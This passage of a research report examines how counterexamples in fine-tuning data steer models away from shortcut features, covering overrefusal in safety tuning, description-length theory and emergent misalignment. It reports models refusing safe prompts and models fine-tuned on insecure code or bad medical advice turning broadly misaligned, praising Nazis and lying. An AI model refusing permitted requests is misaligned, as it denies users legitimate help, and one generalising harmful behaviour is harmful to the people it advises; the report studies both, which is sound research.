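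This is good evidence that ease and evidence can make up for each other, at least for grammar and small models. But the study shows a correlation, and its authors say they did not establish a causal link. They also tested only seven rates between 0% and 50%, so the number of counterexamples needed is known only roughly.

The English datasets never included the intended feature on its own, which is a more serious problem for safety. A model following the "both" rule would also have passed the test, yet in the refusal example it would still help someone take a relative's savings. The tests on number sequences did include the intended feature alone. With harder intended features, the networks did well on sequences with both features but not always on sequences with only the intended one.

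### More pretraining reduces the number needed

If ease of extraction matters, the number of counterexamples a model later needs should depend on its pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Learning Which Features Matter* with RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. They pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

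They then fine-tuned every model on 20 tasks that each paired a grammatical feature with a surface feature. In one task, all the positive sentences had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the". They replaced 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of about 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples of two kinds, some with only the grammatical feature and some with only the surface feature. The test also included both kinds, so a model could not pass it by requiring both features or by accepting either one.

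| Pretraining text | Counterexamples at which the model switched to grammar |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | Switch still incomplete at 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 30 and 100 |
| 1 billion words | Between 10 and 30 |
| About 30 billion words | Partly switched with none |

The models with little pretraining had mostly learned the grammatical features already. When no surface feature competed, nearly all of them could classify new sentences by grammar, though two features were too hard for models pretrained on less than 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that a model needs much more pretraining text to prefer a grammatical feature than to represent it.

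The table averages over large differences between tasks. Models readily ignored sentence length but strongly preferred capitalisation. When an irregular past-tense verb competed with title case, the model pretrained on 1 billion words needed 100 counterexamples to switch reliably to the verb, while the public model needed 10.

The public model's pretraining text was also more varied, so the amount of text may not explain all of its advantage. Today's language models have had far more pretraining than any of these models. If the trend continues, a few dozen counterexamples could be enough for features that matter throughout ordinary text, as grammar does, though it is unclear whether harmful intent is such a feature.

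### Counting examples or percentages

If a developer with 50 counterexamples in a dataset of 5,000 doubled the dataset by adding matching examples, the counterexamples' share would fall from 1% to 0.5%. This might halve their effect, but the two studies above don't show whether it would, because the number and share of counterexamples rose together in both.

The 37-feature study varied the number of counterexamples separately from their share of the training data. The researcher added counterexamples from both conflict cells and labelled them according to the weaker feature of each pair. The number of counterexamples mattered for both fine-tuned models and probes, but their share of the data did not.

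A probable reason is that an example has little influence once the model gets it right. With two labels, an example's pull on the model's raw score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label. A model that follows the stronger feature might give the correct label a probability of 0.99 on a matching example and 0.01 on a counterexample. The pulls are then 0.01 and 0.99, so one counterexample pulls as hard as 99 matching examples. Matching examples also fit the intended rule, so adding more of them does not push the model away from it. The study did not test this explanation.

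Adding more harmful requests may weaken the effect of the counterexamples, even when adding more general data does not. Chen and colleagues found that harmful training requests collectively make a model more likely to refuse harmless requests that resemble them.

### Filling one of the two empty cells

The researcher also tried a more drastic change, adding one whole conflict cell to the training data and keeping the other for testing. Take language as the stronger feature and code as the intended one. The original data pair Spanish code with label X and English prose with label Y. The researcher adds plenty of English code labelled X, then tests whether the classifier labels Spanish prose Y.

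The third cell moved nearly all of the 663 pairs 10 to 20 nats towards the intended feature. A 10-nat shift in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Even so, the classifier got the fourth cell right in only 69% of cases.

The third cell failed systematically when the gap in feature strength was more than about 12.7 nats. At that gap, the classifier starts out favouring the proxy by odds of roughly 330,000 to 1, and a shift of 10 to 20 nats is often too small to overcome it. Most of the failures involved safety features such as lying. The third cell also had almost no effect when the stronger feature was leetspeak, which alters the whole text.

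These failures can happen because two rules fit all three cells. In the example, a classifier can label all three correctly by using Y only for text that is both English and prose, but it will then mislabel Spanish prose. Similarly, if the third cell for refusals is harmless requests with violent words, a model can still learn to refuse only requests that are both harmful and violently worded.

The low success rate for safety features is a reason for caution, but it was measured in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with AI-written passages. Mislabelled passages would be a particular problem in the third cell, because a counterexample with the wrong label supports the proxy. Harmfulness was also more competitive in the 27-billion-parameter model, so the gap a third cell has to overcome may be smaller in larger models.

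### More safety data without more counterexamples

Developers often improve safety by adding more harmful requests with refusals, as in the "kill" example. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) measured the effects by adding between 100 and 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 general examples from Alpaca, then fine-tuning two of Meta's LLaMA models and a Falcon model. The harmful requests came from a collection of attempts to provoke bad answers from Anthropic's models. GPT-3.5 wrote the new responses, most of which were refusals.

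Only 100 safety examples made responses less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful. The models' general abilities did not noticeably suffer. But with 2,000 safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe prompts from an early version of XSTest. That figure has a sampling margin of error of about 14 percentage points, but overrefusal generally rose with the amount of safety data.

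Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few examples like those in XSTest, which this report calls counterexamples. They did not test this by adding such examples. Refusals also rose from about 0.5% to 9% of the training data, which could have made the model more cautious however a prompt was worded.

One study found that the variety of training examples matters as well as their number. Some models were trained on harmful questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", and others on the same requests written as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The models trained on questions complied more often with harmful instructions, while training on a mixture of the two forms produced relatively safe responses. The models trained on questions may have learned to refuse partly because of the request's form, and more questions would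 not have corrected that.

Kim and Kim repeated the test of quantity in 2026 with newer models and 256 to 2,048 safety examples. They also varied the response, using either a bare refusal sentence or only the reason for refusing. The table gives the share of safe XSTest prompts that the models answered, counting an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal.

| Model | Bare refusals, 256 examples | Bare refusals, 2,048 examples | Reasons only, 256 examples | Reasons only, 2,048 examples |
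|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 16% | 71% | 70% |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 41% | 75% | 68% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 40% | 68% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31% | 20% | 65% | 54% |

With bare refusals, the extra safety data made the models much less helpful and only slightly safer. The models already complied with at most 5% of the prompts in each of two harmful test sets after 256 examples, and with at most 1% after 2,048. The trend appears in all four models, but its size varies widely. Llama 3.1 barely changed when the responses contained only reasons, although the requests were the same. The frequency of words in the requests therefore can't explain the whole increase in overrefusal.

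More safety data do not always make a model safer either. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that lose some of their safety training when developers fine-tune them for another task, such as school maths. The researchers added one safety example for every hundred task examples. After fine-tuning on the tasks alone, Llama 3 8B Instruct gave unsafe responses to 20% of harmful requests on average. Adding random examples from Aegis, a public safety dataset, lowered the rate to 7.5%, but adding the same number from BeaverTails, another public safety dataset, raised it to 59%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to noisy examples in BeaverTails.

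In the maths experiment, raising the proportion of BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data greatly reduced harmful responses, but adding more sometimes increased them again. Changes that improved safety usually also increased overrefusal on XSTest.

Their other results suggest which examples to add. They sorted the harmful Aegis requests by whether the model already refused them, and used the same refusal as the training response for every request. For all three models, training on requests the model had answered unsafely improved safety more than training on requests it already refused. DataRx, their selection method, applies the same idea by comparing the activations for the model's own response with those for the reference refusal. Choosing BeaverTails examples this way lowered Llama 3's rate of unsafe responses from 59% to 14%. All these examples were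 harmful requests, so the study does not show whether the same selection would work for harmless counterexamples.

Lu and colleagues varied the number of harmful prompts in the stage that separates harmful from harmless requests before safety training. They kept 250 harmless prompts that look harmful and used between one and five times as many harmful prompts. The smallest Qwen model did best with two to three times as many. With fewer, the harmful prompts gave too little coverage, and with five times as many, they dominated the loss. This suggests that the ratio matters, but the best ratio may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning, because this stage compares pairs of prompts and the number of harmful pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of harmful prompts.

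Other studies simply adopt a ratio. In *FalseReject*, Zhang and colleagues used nine general examples for every safety example because earlier work had done so.

### How many counterexamples to collect

These experiments don't give a single number. For grammar, a well-pretrained model needed somewhere between zero and 100 counterexamples among 10,000 sentences. For some safety features in a small model, even a full cell of counterexamples was not enough. The closest results for refusals used on the order of hundreds of examples, but they disagree. The 248 stripped requests in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* helped much more than a similar number of XSTest prompts did in Lu and colleagues' experiments, perhaps because the stripped requests matched the harmful training requests more closely.

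A fixed percentage of counterexamples is a poor target, because adding general data does not necessarily dilute their effect. Adding harmful requests is riskier. Overrefusal rose when researchers did this without adding counterexamples, so it makes sense to collect new harmless counterparts at the same time. The best counterexamples are probably requests that the current model gets wrong. A developer can reasonably start with a few hundred and keep doubling the number until performance on new conflict cases, preferably written by someone else, stops improving.

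The training data needs both harmless requests in alarming language and harmful requests in mild language, even if the immediate problem is overrefusal. Many safety datasets include some of the latter, but a developer has to count them to know whether a particular dataset does.

None of the refusal studies above varied the number of counterexamples while keeping the harmful requests fixed, and then repeated the test with a larger dataset. That experiment would show whether the result of the 37-feature study holds for refusals. It would need separate counts for the two conflict cells, because 200 questions about killing computer processes may do nothing to make a model refuse a politely worded request for help with theft. The refusal studies that varied the amount of data used models with at most 13 billion parameters, so the largest current models could need far fewer counterexamples.

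## Does the model choose the rule with the shorter description?

Developers would need less trial and error if they could calculate the number of counterexamples in advance. The minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978, makes this possible in principle. It treats learning as data compression, so the best rule is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to state the rule and then write down the training labels using it. If neural networks learn in roughly this way, a model will follow a proxy as long as the proxy gives the shorter total.

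### Counting bits for a topic rule and an intent rule

If two people have the same list of requests but only one knows which of them the example responses refuse, that person can send the other a rule, followed by whatever information the rule leaves out. Each label (refused or not refused) takes −log₂ *p* bits to send, where *p* is the probability the rule gives that label.

Suppose all the harmful requests in a training set are about poison. The topic rule, "refuse requests about poison", takes 20 bits to state, and a rule about harmful intent takes 120. (Both numbers are invented.) Both rules give the right result on every request in the set that isn't about poison, so only the requests about poison can distinguish them. Of these, 1% are harmless, such as a question about which houseplants are poisonous to cats.

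The intent rule predicts every label, so its total stays at 120 bits. The topic rule does best if it predicts a refusal with probability 0.99. Each harmful request then adds −log₂ 0.99, about 0.0145 bits, to its total, and each harmless one adds −log₂ 0.01, about 6.64 bits. The average is 0.081 bits per request about poison, so the topic rule loses its initial 100-bit advantage after about 1,240 such requests. The table gives the same calculation for other shares of harmless requests.

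| Harmless share of requests about poison | Topic rule's cost per request | Requests about poison before the intent rule is shorter | Counterexamples among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 bits | Never | None |
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | About 8,770 | 9 |
| 1% | 0.081 bits | About 1,240 | 12 |
| 10% | 0.469 bits | About 213 | 21 |

Without counterexamples, the totals are 20 and 120 bits for a dataset of any size, so adding data never changes which rule has the shorter total. Between the second row and the last, the share of counterexamples grows a hundredfold, but the number needed to change the result only about doubles.

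Adding more harmful requests about poison does not make the topic rule the shorter description either. With 12 counterexamples, describing the labels under this rule takes 97 bits in a set of 1,200 requests about poison and 137 bits in a set of 12,000, because rarer exceptions take more bits to identify. This fits the 37-feature study's finding that the number of counterexamples matters, rather than their share. Overrefusal did rise when researchers added harmful requests to real training data, but those data probably contained few counterexamples.

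A stricter version of the principle appears in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), where the learner picks the shortest rule consistent with every example. A single correctly labelled counterexample would then eliminate the topic rule. Trained networks tolerate more exceptions, since the models that McCoy and colleagues tested kept relying on shared words despite 261 counterexamples. The 2026 paper guarantees that if the true rule takes *k* bits to state, a number of examples proportional to *k*/*ε* is enough to bring the strict learner's error rate down to *ε*. This guarantee covers only new examples of the same kind as the training data, so it doesn't apply to conflict cases that the training data lack.

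### How long is a rule for a neural network?

The figures of 20 and 120 bits depend on the language used to state the rules. In English, "refuse requests about poison" and "refuse requests meant to cause harm" are about equally long. In a programming language, a search for the word "poison" takes one line, while a test for harmful intent would take an enormous program. Every measure of complexity amounts to a choice of language, and no language makes everything short, because at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> rules can have descriptions of *k* bits or fewer. To predict what a network will learn, we need to know which rules are short for that network.

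Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, measure this by how quickly the network learns. They assume that a network trained on *N* examples ends up with the model *p* that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* · *D*(*p*)

*L*(*p*) is the model cost, the number of bits needed to describe the model. *D*(*p*) is the excess cost per example, the average number of bits wasted by using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. In the poison example with 1% counterexamples, *D* is 0.081 for the topic rule and 0 for the intent rule. A simple model therefore gives way to a more complex and more accurate one at

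*N*\* = (*L*<sub>complex</sub> − *L*<sub>simple</sub>) / (*D*<sub>simple</sub> − *D*<sub>complex</sub>)

To estimate *L*, they use the same kind of block-by-block procedure as Lovering and colleagues, in which a network trained on the earlier labels predicts the next ones. Marty and colleagues then subtract the bits that the finished network would have needed for the same labels, which leaves only the cost of learning:

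*L*(*p*) ≈ Σ<sub>*i*</sub> [bits for label *i* before training on it − bits for label *i* from the finished network]

Suppose the finished network needs 0.1 bits per label. During training, it needed 0.9 bits for each of the first 100 labels, 0.5 for each of the next 100, and 0.2 for each of the 200 after that. The model's description length is the total excess over 0.1 bits per label, which is 100 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.4 + 200 × 0.1 = 140 bits. If the network had reached 0.1 bits per label after 50 examples, the description would have been much shorter. By this definition, a feature is "simple" if the network learns it from few examples.

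### An experiment with coloured digits

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small pictures of handwritten digits. Each network had to decide whether the digit was at least 5. Each picture also had a colour and, in some versions, a watermark made of 32 black or white pixels in the rightmost column. The networks were small, with two hidden layers of 256 units, and started from random weights.

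In one experiment, the shape of the digit always gave the right answer, while colour gave it in 75% of the pictures. Someone who knows only the colour still needs 0.81 bits per picture to specify the label, but a network can learn the colour rule from very few pictures. So a network should rely on colour when the training dataset is small and on shape when it is large.

The researchers used separate training runs to calculate the switching point, the dataset size at which shape should overtake colour. For each feature, they shuffled all the others so that only that one was informative, trained a network, and measured its description length and how well it predicted labels in the original data.

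They then trained new networks on the original data at many dataset sizes and looked for the switch directly. They shuffled one feature at a time among the test pictures and recorded how much accuracy fell. The switch occurs at the dataset size where shuffling the shapes starts to lower accuracy more than shuffling the colours does.

The networks switched features close to the predicted point. They also switched earlier when colour was less reliable, as the theory predicts. Marty and colleagues repeated the comparison with different feature reliabilities and numbers of watermark patterns. Across all these versions, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The points in their plot also lie close to the line of perfect agreement, which a high correlation doesn't guarantee, because every prediction could be off by the same factor. The theory is less accurate about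 how the switch happens. It predicts an abrupt change from one feature to the other, but the networks changed gradually and used both for a while.

### When more data makes a model less robust

In another experiment, the researchers flipped 15% of the labels at random, so that shape matched the label only 85% of the time. They also used two colour codes equally often. In one, red stood for "5 or above" and green for "below 5", and in the other the colours were reversed. Colour alone therefore didn't predict the label, but the watermark showed which code applied, because each code had its own set of 50 patterns. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could use the colour to get every label right, including the flipped ones.

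Memorising 100 patterns has a high model cost, and relying on shape has an excess cost of about 0.61 bits per picture. With a moderate amount of data, shape gives the shorter total. With a lot of data, the watermarks do. The networks behaved accordingly. Their reliance on shape rose at first, peaked at intermediate dataset sizes and then fell as they switched to the watermarks. The more data they had, the better they did on pictures like the training pictures, and the worse they would do on pictures with unfamiliar watermarks. The more watermark patterns a network has to memorise, the later it should switch. (One caption in the paper says "earlier", which contradicts both the main text and the theory.)

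Something similar could happen with safety data. Suppose two teams of annotators apply different policies to borderline requests, and each team's requests have a characteristic format. A rule about intent can't account for the disagreements between the teams. With enough data, recognising the format and applying that team's policy improves the fit enough to justify a longer rule, although users' requests will have neither format. Marty and colleagues point out that limiting the amount of data can prevent this kind of switch. Making the two teams' labels consistent is probably better, because it removes the benefit of recognising the format without discarding data.

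No such experiment exists for safety data, and the digit experiments differ greatly from safety fine-tuning. Their networks were trained from scratch, and each competing solution used separate features. In language, features overlap, and several may each predict part of the label.

### What a pretrained model has already paid for

Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining shortens the description of complex features because the model has already learned much of the structure it needs. In the poison example, suppose pretraining reduces the intent rule from 120 bits to 30, which narrows the gap between the two rules from 100 bits to 10. At 1% counterexamples, the intent rule would then give the shorter total description after about 124 requests about poison, including one or two counterexamples. If the intent rule took less than 20 bits, it would give the shorter description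 even without counterexamples.

Warstadt and colleagues found this pattern for grammar, where models with more pretraining needed fewer counterexamples.

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for fine-tuning that starts from the pretrained model. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of the model. Both have the training inputs, but only Alice has the labels. She sends Bob one label at a time, encoded using the model's current predictions. After each label, Alice and Bob apply the same training step to their copies. Bob ends up with the same trained model as Alice without being sent any weights.

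The excess description length (EDL) is the number of bits Alice sent, minus the number she would need for equally many new labels with the finished model:

EDL = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> − *n* · ℓ<sub>test</sub>

Here ℓ<sub>*i*</sub> is the model's loss on label *i* just before it trains on that label, *n* is the number of labels, and ℓ<sub>test</sub> is the finished model's average loss on new examples. The difference measures how much the model has learned that carries over to new data. If the labels are random, EDL is about zero however long training lasts, because memorising random labels doesn't help the model predict new ones.

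Donoway and colleagues use the measure to separate two kinds of fine-tuning: elicitation, where the model already has an ability and only has to learn when to use it, and teaching, where it has to acquire the ability. *Bits That Count* reports the accompanying experiments, in which elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching, and a few bits from a single example were often enough to unlock a large part of a model's best performance. Teaching a model a skill such as multiplication beforehand reduced the information it later needed by a factor of about 10 to 100. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a similar conclusion by restricting how many weights can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights recovered up to half of the performance gap.

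A single label can have such a large effect because it may eliminate whole rules. Four rules fit the two filled cells of the grid of violent wording and harmful intent. Answering "How do I kill a Python process?" eliminates the word rule and the "either" rule. Refusing the courteous request about a relative's savings then eliminates the "both" rule, which leaves only the intent rule. These two examples would be enough for a learner that started with equal probability on all four rules. In practice models need tens or hundreds, presumably because they start with a strong bias toward some of the rules.

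If a pretrained model already represents harmful intent well, learning to refuse on that basis would be elicitation, and a handful of good counterexamples might be enough. But the elicitation experiments covered tasks such as arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions, not refusals.

EDL alone also can't show which feature a model has learned. Donoway and colleagues say that it measures how much predictions improve, not how they improve. If wording and intent always match, a model that follows the words and a model that follows the intent predict new matching examples equally well. Any conflict cases in the test data count only in proportion to how common they are. If handling a conflict case correctly saves 6.64 bits and conflict cases make up 1% of the data, the saving averages 0.066 bits per example.

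Applying the measure to refusals would raise two further problems. Refusals tend to repeat stock phrases, which a model picks up quickly, so bits counted over the whole reply would partly measure how fast it learned to write "I'm sorry". Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the part of the output that carries the answer, which here would be the choice between refusing and helping. The measured length of a rule also depends on the training procedure, including the learning rate, so it can vary even for one model.

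### Does the theory predict anything?

Marty and colleagues measure each feature's description length in separate training runs, before the features compete. This avoids the circularity of calling whichever feature a model learns the one with the shorter description. But their measure is based on how fast the same kind of network learns the feature, so their result could be restated without mentioning compression: a network first uses the features that it learns fastest on their own, and moves to slower ones when the faster ones cause too many errors. This rule makes accurate predictions in their experiments, but it does not explain why a network learns colour faster than shape. Each estimate also requires many training runs, so a developer who already has conflict cases would need less compute to train the model once and test it on them.

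A test is more independent if it measures complexity without training a network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on small transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one of their three tasks, each training sequence lists balls drawn from one of *D* urns, and the model has to predict the next ball. It could memorise the contents of all *D* urns and work out which one the balls came from, or it could estimate the proportions using only the balls drawn so far, which also works for new urns. Memorising gives better predictions on the training urns, but its description gets longer with every urn.

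Wurgaft and colleagues wrote a program for each strategy, compressed the code and its data with several ordinary file compressors, and took the smallest file size as the strategy's complexity *K*. Their formula for the log-odds that the model memorises is

*γ* · *N*<sup>1−*α*</sup> · Δ*ℓ* − ln 2 · (*K*<sub>mem</sub><sup>*β*</sup> − *K*<sub>gen</sub><sup>*β*</sup>)

Δ*ℓ* is the advantage in average loss from memorising, and *N* is the number of training steps. With *α* = 0, *β* = 1 and *γ* = 1, the formula weighs saved bits against extra bits one for one, as in the poison example, but Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to the behaviour of trained transformers. The fitted formula matched the transformers' predictions very closely, including in conditions not used for fitting. The average rank correlation was 0.97 for the urns, and results were similarly good for the other two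 tasks. The formula also correctly implied that the training time before a model switches to memorising grows more than proportionally with the number of urns.

The file sizes predict how the switching point moves when the number of urns changes, but they don't predict the point from scratch, because the constants are fitted. Under the fitted values, evidence also builds up more slowly than in proportion to the amount of training, unlike in the simple theory. If the same is true of fine-tuning on refusals, a calculation like the one for the poison example could underestimate how many examples a model needs.

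Wider networks had a smaller complexity penalty and memorised more easily. A larger model might therefore be quicker to adopt a long rule, whether the rule concerns intent or which annotation team a request came from.

In another experiment, description length affected a model with 86 million parameters but not smaller models, although the theory seemed to require an effect there too. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained transformers from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Wrong solutions that all follow one false rule have a short description, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. So a model that compresses its data should favour correct solutions over random errors but not over a consistent false rule. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct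 solution 59% of the probability when the errors were random and 49% when they followed one rule. Smaller models showed no preference for correct solutions in either case.

Krestnikov then varied the length of the false rule directly. The rule multiplied two numbers and added an offset from a table of between 1 and 64 entries. With a longer table, the false rule takes more bits to describe, so the model should favour the correct answer more strongly. The results below are for the 86-million-parameter model, where 50% means no preference.

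| Entries in the table | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer's share against the one wrong answer in the data | 55.6% | 60.7% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
| Correct answer's share against all the wrong answers the rule could give | 55.6% | 51.9% | 52.6% | 51.3% |

The first row's apparently strong support for the theory is misleading, because a model that has not learned which offset applies will spread its probability over several wrong answers. If it gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones, the correct answer is ten times as likely as any single wrong one, even though the wrong answers together are just as likely. The second row corrects for this, and the preference no longer grows with the length of the rule. Krestnikov concludes that the experiments, though motivated by compression, do not establish it as the mechanism.

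In this experiment, every problem had both a correct and a wrong answer in the training data, so no single rule could fit and the model had to divide its probability between two. Safety fine-tuning data rarely pair the same request with both a refusal and an answer. There, several rules fit the data, and the question is which one the model learns. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the broad claim that networks prefer whatever is shorter to describe than against the digit results. Krestnikov also found that in larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, the correct answer's share fell from about 5 points above an even split to 7 below when the model could learn which wrong answer went with which problem. So the predictability of an error seems to matter, even if the length of its rule does not.

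Two results in the 37-feature study are also hard for the simple theory to explain. In a contest between mood and confidence, the model learned mood when happy texts were confident, but confidence when happy texts were hesitant. Each feature on its own should have the same description length in both pairings, so the same one should have won both times. The second result is that the classifiers trained on three of the four cells got the remaining cell right in only 69% of cases, even though a rule based on the intended feature alone fits all three and should be shorter than a rule that combines both features. Both results would fit the theory if a network finds some combinations as easy to learn as a single feature, which may be true. But a researcher would then have to measure how easily the network learns every plausible combination, not just each feature.

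### Refusal rules remain unmeasured

No study appears to have measured the description length of a refusal rule based on harmful intent, or compared it with that of a rule based on words or topics. The evidence from language concerns other features. In experiments by Lovering and colleagues, description length predicted which grammatical features models learned. In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) found that description length was a sensitive measure of how sequence-to-sequence networks tend to generalise.

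Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) came closest to a safety experiment in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They measured the description lengths of pairs of features in GPT-2, an early language model, before fine-tuning it. When the training data had no counterexamples, the model did better on conflict cases if the intended feature had the relatively shorter description. They also ran a version with toxic text, but the features were marks such as a rating or a space at the start of the prompt, which are much easier to define than harmful intent.

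A direct test on refusals looks feasible for small models. A researcher could fine-tune copies of the same pretrained model on two datasets, one where only violent wording predicts refusal and one where only intent does, and measure how hard each rule is to learn. The researcher could use the difference to predict the number of counterexamples needed, then check the prediction with further training runs. The second dataset is harder to build because the harmful and harmless requests must have the same mix of wording, which requires collecting both kinds of conflict cases with reliable labels. A developer would want to add these same examples to the training data anyway.

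## Why do models sometimes learn a broader rule than the data require?

A model can also go wrong by dropping a condition rather than replacing it with a wrong one. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on thousands of medical questions, each paired with harmful advice. Both "give bad medical advice" and "behave badly in general" fit these data because every question is medical. The two rules lead to different answers only on non-medical questions.

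Models often learn something close to the broad rule. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security flaws that the user had not asked for. As Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated prompts. The flawed code alone can't explain the effect, because most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

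### Training a model to give only bad medical advice

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the narrow rule with the broad one directly in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They conclude that models can learn either, but that the broad rule is more stable and more efficient. The figures here come from their earlier write-up of the experiments.

A chat model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers, meaning harmful or malicious ones, to about 40% of general questions. Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data did not teach the model the narrower rule of giving bad advice only on medical questions. The model was still broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice. With one bad example for every twelve good ones, the general misalignment was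 gone, but the model now gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

A penalty worked better. The researchers collected good and bad advice on other subjects and trained the model to minimise

(loss on the bad medical advice) + *λ* · (KL divergence from the original model on other subjects)

KL divergence measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, here the model's predictions before and after fine-tuning. The number *λ* sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. With a large enough *λ*, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow rule, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce it.

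To see why, the researchers compared narrow and broad solutions of the same form, either a single vector added to one layer's activations or a LoRA adapter. A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original weights fixed.

The researchers tested how large a change each solution needs by multiplying the trained weights by a range of factors and recording the loss on the bad medical advice at each size. The narrow solutions usually needed larger weights to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the broad solutions. Fine-tuning starts from no change, so it may well first reach a solution that needs only a small one.

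Another test added noise. The researchers replaced the trained weights *x* with

*x*′ = √(1 − *ε*²) · *x* + *ε* · *y*

where *y* is a random direction perpendicular to *x*. At *ε* = 0.1, the result keeps 99.5% of *x* and adds a tenth of *y*. The loss of the narrow solutions rose faster at every noise level, which suggests that they depend on more exact settings of the weights.

Finally, the researchers took models that had learned the narrow rule, removed the penalty, and continued training on the bad medical advice. The models became broadly misaligned again.

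The penalty pulls the narrow solution away from the best fit to the medical data, so some of the gap in loss may come from the penalty instead of the rule. The last test is more convincing because a model didn't stay narrow while improving its fit after the penalty was removed, even though it could have.

The results also show that the broad rule has a lower loss than the narrow rule, even though every training example is medical and the narrow rule seems to cover them all. In the example of violent words and harmful intent, both rules had exactly the same loss.

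### Why would the broader rule fit better?

One explanation, which the team offers as a guess, is that a narrow rule can produce a high loss when the model misjudges whether it applies. A model that gives bad advice only on medical questions must first decide whether a question is medical. If it misses a medical question, it gives the training answer a very low probability, which sharply increases the loss.

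Some invented numbers show the effect. A broad model gives every training answer a probability of 0.9, for an average loss of −ln 0.9, about 0.105. A narrow model gives a probability of 0.95 on the 98% of questions it classifies as medical and 0.01 on the other 2%. Its average probability is higher, at 0.93, but its average loss is also higher, at 0.98 × 0.051 + 0.02 × 4.6, or about 0.142, because the 2% add more loss than the better predictions on the 98% remove.

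A reader of the early results objected that language models are very good at recognising medical questions. A model could also treat any question it was unsure about as medical. This would cause no errors in training, where every question is medical, and it still wouldn't lead the model to praise dictators.

The objection seems especially strong for medical data, where the condition is about as easy as a condition can be. One possible reply is that the model must learn to connect the condition to its behaviour, and does this badly at first, while a rule with no condition works from the start. The broad rule also has a shorter description length. But a slow start can't explain why models that had already learned the narrow rule abandoned it. The misfire explanation makes the testable prediction that the narrow model's extra loss should come from a handful of medical questions with very high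 losses.

To learn the broader rule, the model must already have something like "behave badly" available as a simple change. Wang et al. (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, compared activations before and after fine-tuning and found several features that correspond to misaligned characters, including a "toxic persona" that most strongly controls emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of activation directions of this kind in a model before any fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning lowered broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning it produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. This is good evidence that fine-tuning uses directions the model already has, though it doesn't explain why pretraining produces them.

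If models learn the broader rule because the condition is hard to learn, a more obvious condition should help. *flamingos among other things reduce emergent misalignment* reports an experiment that put strange system prompts before the misaligned training examples. The resulting models were less misaligned in general, but they misbehaved when a question resembled the training data or when the strange prompt was present.

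### How much depends on the measurement?

Several studies from 2026 question how robust emergent misalignment is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, were consistently more misaligned after training on insecure code. Three more showed the effect in one of two training runs.

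The effect also appeared late in training. In five of the seven runs that showed it, Schreiber and Goldstein found an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from partway through training, that had learned at least 90% of the coding task without detectable misalignment. This seems to contradict the idea that the narrow rule is hard to learn. It could also be that, even with no penalty to remove, these models did what Soligo's team saw after removing one, learning the narrow task first and moving to the broad rule as training continued. A checkpoint counted as having no detectable misalignment if its difference from the secure-code model was not statistically significant, so a small amount of misalignment could have gone unnoticed.

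Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule during training on risky financial advice to look for a better solution. No run fitted the bad advice as well as another while behaving clearly better in general. This gives some support to Soligo and colleagues, but varying the learning rate explores only a few of the solutions that training could reach.

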